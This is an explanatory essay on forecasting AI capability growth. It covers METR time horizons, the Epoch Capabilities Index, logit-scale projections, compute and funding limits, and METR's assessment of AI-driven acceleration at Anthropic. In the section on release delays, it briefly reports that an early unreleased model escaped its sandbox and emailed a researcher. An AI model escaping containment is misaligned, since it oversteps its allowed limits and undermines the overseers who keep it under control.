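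In Time Horizon 1.1, METR responded by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

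### How fast the horizon has grown

On the 1.1 tasks, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon is one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), two hours for o3 (April 2025), 3.6 hours for GPT-5, 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the last model on that chart, has a horizon of roughly 16 hours, the level at which METR's warning starts to apply.

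METR summarises such figures as a doubling time. The table shows how much the doubling time depends on which tasks are used and the year the data starts.

| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
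| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1 | since 2024 | 109 days | | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | | 17 times |

The seven-month doubling time that METR announced in March 2025 covers the whole period from 2019. The four-month figure common in later reports rounds the 131-day doubling time for models since 2023. Newsroom America confuses the two, giving four months for the original chart. A doubling time is ambiguous without the years it covers.

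When METR changed its tasks, the measured trend changed too, even though the models were the same. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon rose 26-fold on the old tasks, from 5.4 to 138 minutes, and 61-fold on the new ones, from 3.5 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. The confidence intervals don't fully account for the choice of tasks, since METR never had a rigid rule for which ones to include.

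Using the longer TH2 tasks that METR added in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. This is faster than January's estimate of 4.3 months for models since 2023, but slower than the 89 days (2.9 months) that the same January data gave for models since 2024. The new estimate is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026, but better evidence that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 still appears when longer tasks are included.

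METR assumes that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated how difficulty rises with length, using a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. Their method predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. Their curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

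The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, released in 2023, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, which Lee puts at 40 minutes. The trend since 2024 starts inside that stretch, so the tasks may account for some of the speed in the 89-day figure. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warn that the longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or a steep one, that METR's usual curve would not show.

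Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. They involve no other people or agents, mistakes rarely have consequences, and a program can always check the answer. METR has said much the same, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI reports a 46% success rate on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below the 16 hours METR had measured for Mythos Preview in May. Forecasters should therefore treat the horizon as a fair record of how models have improved on clean tasks with a checkable answer.

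### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI also addresses the problem of short-lived benchmarks, but Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it rather than from the time humans need. It uses item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

The method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores at once. The models don't have to take the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and a later one took B and C, their results on B show how far apart they are, and the whole chain ends up on one scale. In a simple version, the expected score is

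score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the ability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose s is 0.1, an old benchmark has difficulty 130, and a newer one has difficulty 150. A model with ability 140 scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. A successor with ability 154 scores 92% and 60%. The 14-point gain in ability adds 19 percentage points on the old benchmark and 33 on the new one. Someone who watched only the old benchmark would think progress was slow.

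According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and may use different tests, so the gap between them is too small to show that progress has sped up.

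Because the ECI combines so many benchmarks, a point has no meaning outside the index, and nobody can say how 14 more points would affect a software team. Naam argues that people who convert ECI scores into time horizons badly overestimate the length of real research tasks that an AI can finish. The index also covers much more than coding, which makes it a useful check when another measure jumps. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview appeared to break the trend on METR's chart but was not far off the trend on the ECI.

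Anthropic keeps a similar index, and METR's staff saw the data behind it when they worked inside the company from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's figure, in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

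This is the best evidence of a recent acceleration, but it has serious weaknesses. METR says the index measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

The data that did appear suggest that the lasting speedup may be smaller. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the index and cites a recent trend of 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, close to Epoch's 14. dprkay suspects that much of the change was a single jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the points quite well. A forecaster who accepts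 that reading should project only the faster growth, because the jump will not recur unless Anthropic makes another such move.

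## Projecting a trend one to two years ahead

A starting value and a doubling time are enough for a simple projection:

future value = present value × 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time, in the same unit. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles 12/7, or about 1.7, times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 3.3 (2^1.7) in one year and about 11 in two. The table shows the same calculation for two faster rates from METR's data and applies all three rates to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

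| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | 16 hours becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 172 hours |
| 4.3 months | 7 times | 48 times | 766 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 1,626 hours |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, counts 167 hours as a month of a skilled person's work and 2,000 hours as a year. On that scale, the three answers are one month, four and a half months and almost ten months. They apply to April 2028, because t is measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. A forecaster who measured t from December 2026 would date them eight months too late.

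The same formula, turned round, gives the date at which a trend reaches a threshold:

time needed = d × log₂(threshold / present value)

Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, which is 25 months at the fastest rate in the table and 49 at the slowest.

An error in the starting value has a limited effect that stays proportionally the same however far ahead the forecast goes. If the true horizon was 8 hours instead of 16, every later value halves and every date moves one doubling time later. But an error in the growth rate compounds over time. The fastest rate in the table gives three times as much growth as the slowest after one year, and more than nine times as much after two.

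The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without one, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off. A forecaster who expects a slowdown has to argue for it from the causes of progress, because the data don't show when it would come.

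### Which years to fit

Two-year projections disagree mostly because they start the trend in different years. At the doubling times METR (2026) published in January, the horizon would grow 13-fold in two years on the trend since 2019 (doubling every 196 days), 48-fold on the trend since 2023 (131 days) and almost 300-fold on the trend since 2024 (89 days).

The choice of window changes projected two-year growth by a factor of more than 20, while the usual statistical error changes it by a factor of about five. The confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to two-year growth of between 23 and 113 times. Rounding has a small effect too. People usually quote the 196-day doubling time as seven months, although it is nearer to six and a half, and this lowers the two-year figure from 13 times to 11.

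Published projections also depend on which trend is extended. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, estimates that agents could carry out week-long projects in the late 2020s if the long-term trend continues, or in late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent trend does.

*The Customer Is the Builder* handles uncertainty in the trend better than most. It fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, excluding models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours, and refits each line to 10,000 random resamples of the models. It reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and warns that this range reflects only which models happen to be in the sample. Uncertainty in METR's tasks would widen it further.

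A longer window has more data, but much of it comes from models built by older methods. A shorter window stays closer to current methods but has few data points. METR's January set contains 11 record-setting models in all. The fit since 2024 uses less than two years of releases to project two years ahead.

Later results give a rough test of the three rates. As of March 2026, METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.9 hours. Mythos Preview came four and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the rates predict horizons of about 8, 10 and 14 hours. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. The fastest rate gave the closest prediction, but the interval excludes only the slowest rate's prediction, and only narrowly. This comparison also ignores the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate.

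In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which lies between the two faster rates and is based on longer tasks. For a two-year projection of METR's horizon, a central doubling time of about four months is reasonable, with seven months as the slow case and three as the fast one. The projected growth still ranges from about 11-fold to 256-fold.

All these rates are for agents with tools and time to reason. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that must answer without writing out intermediate steps. These horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days depending on the subject, though some subjects had few benchmarks and the differences are noisy. That is only about a four- to eightfold increase in two years. A product that needs instant answers, such as a tool that completes a line of code as the programmer types, may improve at closer to this pace.

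### Scores with a ceiling

Benchmark scores need different treatment because they can't exceed 100%. In early December 2024, the best publicly available systems solved about 55% of SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% in November 2025. Extending a straight line through those two scores gives about 107% a year later.

The remedy is to draw the line on the logit scale, where the score p becomes

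logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the ratio of solved to failed tasks. A straight line on this scale multiplies that ratio by the same factor every year, so the score approaches 100% without ever getting there. The calculation takes three steps:

1. At 55%, the ratio is 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. At 80.9% it is 0.809 / 0.191 = 4.24.
2. The ratio therefore grew 3.47 times in a year. Another year of the same growth gives 4.24 × 3.47 = 14.7.
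3. A ratio of 14.7 corresponds to a score of 14.7 / 15.7, or about 94%.

The choice of starting point changes this forecast too. Later in December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3, then unreleased. From that baseline, the ratio grew only 1.67 times during 2025, and extending the logit line gives about 88% for late 2026. A model that scores 88% fails twice as many tasks as one that scores 94%, the other forecast.

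Both forecasts were too slow. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so the higher forecast predicted the right level but put it more than seven months too late. Someone who checked in February would have concluded that the forecasts were too fast, because Claude Opus 4.6 had just scored 80.8%, slightly below its predecessor. One release can make a logit line look far too steep or far too shallow, so judging the slope takes several.

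A projection on the logit scale also requires the correct maximum score. If faulty tasks cap the score at c, the ratio becomes p / (c − p). OpenAI's February 2026 audit implied a limit of 84% for a model that doesn't guess. A forecaster who set c at 84% would have ruled out the score that Mythos Preview reached two months after the audit, so running the projection with more than one value of c is safer.

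### How well such trends have predicted later models

Researchers can test a projection method by fitting the trend to older models only, predicting how newer ones perform and measuring the error.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) did this for six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute. The other four first fitted a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. The measure was either the model's preference rating on the voting site Chatbot Arena or a single number summarising its scores on many benchmarks, which tend to rise and fall together.

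The study sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For frontier models, predicting from release date through the summary number had the smallest typical error, about 8 percentage points, compared with 9.5 through the preference rating and 12.5 from release date alone. Release date predicted better than training compute in both two-step comparisons. It is also easier to use, because companies no longer publish how much compute most frontier models used.

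Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so those errors are weak evidence of how accurate a year-ahead forecast would be. The paper's own forecast is a better test. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the preference-rating method to predict that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 and 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score in January was still 80.9%, six points below the forecast, but Mythos Preview passed 90% in the first week of April, close to the predicted date. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast was more likely to be too low, because it didn't account for reasoning models.

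The paper made a separate forecast of 54% for agents with only basic tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with such tools, against 62.2% in the best public setup, so a trend that mixes the two kinds of result would reflect differences in setups as much as in models. For RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, the paper had scores from only eight models. Its 95% interval for when agents would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan around but reasonable given so few scores.

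The same method would probably do worse today. It depends on preference ratings rising steadily with time, but the top ratings in Arena's general ranking barely moved between February and November 2026, while coding scores kept rising. Any projection that relies on an intermediate measure fails when that measure stops tracking the ability being forecast.

### Has the trend bent?

The projections so far assume a constant rate of improvement on a logarithmic or logit scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended a straight line three years ahead, but noted that every model to raise the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, the kind OpenAI introduced with o1. If reasoning models improve faster than earlier models did, a line fitted to all models will underestimate future progress.

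Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, y = a + bt, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed one bend wherever the data favoured it. The other five, which curved upwards, were a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and the hyperbola y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at the date t₀. The METR figures are logarithms, so a straight line there means exponential growth, and an upward curve means that the doubling time is shrinking.

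To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the early data and used it to predict the later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. It recorded the error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand that the six-month error would be the main test. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

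On the first three measures, the single straight line did poorly and the two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result held for all four ways of preparing the data. On WeirdML, the single line did best, so that measure showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence.

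This is good evidence that progress in coding and mathematics sped up in 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2027 and 2028. Epoch fitted the two lines already knowing that reasoning models were worth separating, and no forecaster could have drawn the second line in the summer of 2024. Epoch also found that several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on any one measure, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

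Curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can differ greatly over two years. Suppose an index is rising by 14 points a year. A straight line adds 7 points in six months and 28 in two years. If the yearly rate also rises by 4 points each year, the index gains 7.5 points in six months and 36 in two years. The curves differ by only half a point at six months, the horizon of Epoch's main test, but by eight points at two years. No test in the study went beyond 12 months, so the choice between those curves for a two-year forecast has to rest on other evidence. Progress may not have sped up at all on tasks that a program can't check, as Epoch points out, and those include most creative work.

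### Converting one measure into another

People often want a number that nobody has measured yet, and they calculate it from one that somebody has. Before METR tested Mythos Preview, one analyst used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to work out a time horizon of 87 hours. Each step looks harmless:

1. Anthropic had fitted one line to its models up to Opus 4.6 and another from there to Mythos Preview. The later line was 4.28 times as steep.
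2. The time horizon had been doubling about every three months. Dividing by 4.28 gives a doubling time of 0.7 months.
3. Two months separated the two models, which makes 2.86 doublings.
4. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and 12 × 2^2.86 = 87.

The result depends almost entirely on the 4.28 figure, which rests on little more than the gap between two models. Anthropic also published a version that starts the second line one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. That line is only 1.86 times as steep, and the same four steps then give 28 hours. The analyst also considered what would happen if the horizon doubled every month from 87 hours. It would exceed 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026, though the analyst called such figures extremely uncertain.

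METR's estimate of at least 16 hours, with an upper limit of 55, was well below 87 hours. Two other conversions came closer. Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results to arrive at about 40 hours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On the day Anthropic announced the model, Donahue (2026) predicted about 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, by directly fitting the relationship between METR results and general ability scores for 14 models released since o1 that had both.

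METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 80% horizon is a fairer test of these methods. Todd expected about 6 hours and Donahue 2.7, and METR found 3.1. Donahue's method probably did better because it had fewer steps and assumed no doubling time. Donahue was also partly lucky, since the estimates ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours using all 19 available models and six curve shapes, and from 5 to 18 hours using single benchmarks. The ability score also implied about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, which METR had measured at 12.

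These conversions can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch's 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is exactly METR's rate for models since 2023. This match doesn't independently confirm METR's rate, because the rule was derived from the models on METR's chart. A forecast that will be judged by METR's chart should use METR's own series.

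Using a converted horizon to predict performance on actual work adds a much larger error. Naam compares horizons calculated from capability scores with the length of research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies. The calculated horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a forecaster who confused the two kinds of horizon would be wrong by a year and a half at the fastest rate in the table above, and by almost three years at the slowest.

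## Checking whether the causes of past gains will last

A four-month doubling time comes from a period when developers kept buying more computation and finding better ways to use it, so extending the trend already assumes they will continue at the same pace. A forecaster should adjust the trend only for causes that will grow faster or slower than before.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple model of how the causes fit together. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. A method that gets the same result from half the calculation doubles A. Developers find such methods by running experiments, and A grows at the rate

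dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute they use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at λg/β. So if a developer's compute grows half as fast, its algorithms will eventually improve half as fast too.

### Compute and the money to pay for it

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. More recent growth is hard to establish because companies rarely publish the figure, but prices are some evidence of it. Todd points out that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If so, Anthropic brought forward later gains, and it can't repeat a fivefold increase every few months.

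Developers pay for compute with revenue and investors' money. By Todd's count, frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Much of the early 2026 growth came from a surge at Anthropic that Todd doubted could last. The economist Robin Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that AI companies' revenue has since levelled off, far below what would justify their spending. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Two months at one company is not much evidence, but a company with flat revenue can keep multiplying its compute only if investors cover the difference.

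Funding may limit AI progress before electricity does. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference site, the researcher Becker cites forecasts that physical limits such as power may remain manageable through 2030. But he adds that even the largest companies and nation states can't increase their spending indefinitely.

The model above shows roughly how much a slowdown would matter. Suppose compute and algorithms contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and that in 2028 compute doubles a quarter less often than before. Effective compute then doubles an eighth less often at first, and a quarter less often once research also slows. Most of the effect of slower research would come too late to matter for a two-year forecast.

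Chips are already scarce enough to affect prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that investment in data centres has risen sharply and the price of memory chips has risen with it. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. The companies that train frontier models can usually outbid everyone else, so higher prices don't cap those models' progress. They are a bigger problem for people who buy a lot of cheap output.

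### Data and reinforcement learning

Data is the hardest input to track, because companies don't publish how much they have or how quickly it is growing. A shortage would limit coding tools less than one might expect, because a model can produce new training material by attempting tasks and keeping the attempts that pass the tests.

Some of the recent growth in reinforcement learning on such tasks may have come from moving compute out of pretraining, which a company can do only once. Raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 10% to 40% quadruples the amount it gets without new chips. Going from 40% to 100% would multiply that amount by only 2.5, and further growth would require more total compute. Hanson mentions a shift of this kind as one possible explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up. In a review of 2025, the blogger gleech also suggests that returns to reinforcement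 learning may get worse, and cites reasons to think that pretraining will struggle for years. Coding scores were still climbing steeply in November 2026, so any such limit was not yet visible.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about these causes comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked there to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

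METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the ECI. The interval for that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, comes from one way of analysing the data, and Bot Mutiny reports that other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

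METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Training compute grew, but its growth did not accelerate. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

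That guess is much higher than earlier estimates. In the spring, Todd thought AI was making progress about 1.2 times as fast. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR was not simply confirming what it already believed. But if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the speedup from AI has risen from about 1.2 to 1.8 times in roughly half a year, which is fast enough to justify some doubt about the 80%.

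AI still mostly assists people at Anthropic. Co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they come from casual polls and describe individuals' speed rather than the whole company's.

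Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the company's progress would in fact require a number of about that size:

1. Effective compute grows through training compute and algorithms together. If training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
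2. Research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to get 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers may need to be about 10 times as productive just to maintain it.

The agreement between 10 and 12 adds little evidence. The 10 is based on METR's conclusion, so it can't be used to confirm that conclusion. METR's earlier research also found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

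METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a lack of data, training compute, compute for experiments or new algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived. The finding also covers only the first year of a two-year forecast.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of this. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing information that a forecaster would want: how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, what Anthropic expects of future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. McCandlish says the redactions are necessary to protect commercial secrets and to avoid helping rivals go faster. He promised in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis,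 which may fill some of the gaps.

The missing evidence could show that METR's estimate is too high or too low. Apart from the index's known weaknesses, METR thinks the estimate may be too high if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes underestimated growth in real-world effects. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration.

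### How much of the speed-up will last

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give a different explanation. According to Naam's summary in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and how much came from AI remains an open question. This conflicts with METR less than it appears to, because METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, but a company also uses compute to test its researchers' ideas.

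Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how much that could matter, using a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is the compute available for research. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. If AI doubles L and Anthropic responds by doubling K, progress doubles, with 55% of the gain coming from labour and 45% from compute (measured on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives AI's share of the speed-up as 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

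Whether AI should get the credit for that extra compute is partly a matter of definition, since AI made it worth buying. The distinction matters for a forecast because better models can make researchers faster still, but research compute adds to the speed-up only as long as Anthropic can afford to keep expanding it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports a similar objection from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

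Some of the acceleration may also have come from Anthropic catching up with rivals. Naam thinks much of it did, and Todd suggested the same in the spring. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up only 1.4 times. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If any of these three explanations is right, 1.9 is the wrong number for forecasting the best tool from any company.

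Catching up can't be the full explanation, though. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. In his view, the newer internal models rule that out because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. dprkay's version, a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also includes a substantial speed-up after the jump.

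If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before October 2025 and AI accounts for 44% to 80% of the extra speed, AI adds about 0.2 to 0.3 times the earlier rate. The rate most likely to last across the whole field is therefore roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times the earlier one, assuming that AI contributes as much at other companies as at Anthropic. METR's doubling time for the horizon fell from 4.3 months in January to 3.6 in November, which is also about 1.2 times as fast, although the tasks changed in between.

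A trend that includes results from 2026 already contains some of this speed-up. If half its data come from after October 2025, the trend includes about half the speed-up, and only another 10 to 15% needs adding. Ignoring this and making a four-month doubling time 1.9 times as fast would give a doubling every 2.1 months, or roughly 2,700-fold growth over two years instead of 64-fold.

The speed-up could also reinforce itself. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But her third step includes a reason for caution, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace as ideas become harder to find. The possibility of a self-reinforcing speed-up justifies leaving room for very fast outcomes, but not making them the central forecast.

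### Why the public may get less

People can't use a model until its developer releases it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model was too dangerous to release, as Kai Williams explains in an article reprinted in Fred Talks (2026). An early version had emailed an Anthropic safety researcher to say it had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. By November METR knew of three more unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report, may be one of the three.

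A constant release delay keeps public tools behind internal ones but doesn't slow their improvement. With a four-month doubling time, a three-month delay leaves the public with a time horizon about 60% as long as the best internal one, both this year and next. Public progress slows only if the delay grows. If the delay grew from three months to nine over a two-year forecast, users would get 18 months of progress in 24, and the horizon would grow 23-fold instead of 64-fold. A complete six-month pause in development would reduce growth by the same amount, unless developers later made up some of the lost time.

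On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. METR's estimate of doubled progress is for October, so the call had no obvious immediate effect at Anthropic. OpenAI says the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing staff moved from other projects. The increase sped up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

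Anthropic's own rules could delay releases further. Rodriguez explains that the company plans to monitor its AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal before they speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had passed an early warning threshold.

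Law has been a weaker restraint in the United States, where the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, AP reports. One serious accident could change that within two years. A limit on research compute, which Tadepalli favours, would slow the development of models as well as their release.

Price also creates a gap between what AI labs use and what their customers use. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, or about $50,000 in a working month, which few customers could afford. gleech adds that companies often save money by serving cheaper versions of their models or by limiting how long the models reason. But like a constant delay, a spending limit seems to affect how good the tools are more than how fast they improve. Redwood Research found that the time horizon still doubled about every three months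 when an agent's budget was only 1/32 of what a human would cost for the same task.

### What carries over to creative work

More compute and better general algorithms help image, video, music and writing tools too. Coding agents can also help developers build these tools faster by writing software and running experiments, but they can't do much to speed up the slowest step, which is finding out whether people prefer the new pictures or songs. METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, so it is not evidence that creative tools are improving twice as fast.

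Reinforcement learning carries over only where a program can check part of the work, such as the spelling of words on a poster. Hanson sees essays as an exception and suggests AI writes them well because developers first trained language models on huge collections of human writing. Further gains from this training are hard to predict because developers have already used much of that writing.

Scarce chips could even make creative tools more expensive as coding models improve. Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that a chip able to do a human software engineer's work should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. At that price, using chips to make cheap short videos would no longer be worthwhile. Video prices show no sign of this yet, and Google cut the price of its video generator by 30% in November.

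### Adjusting the trend

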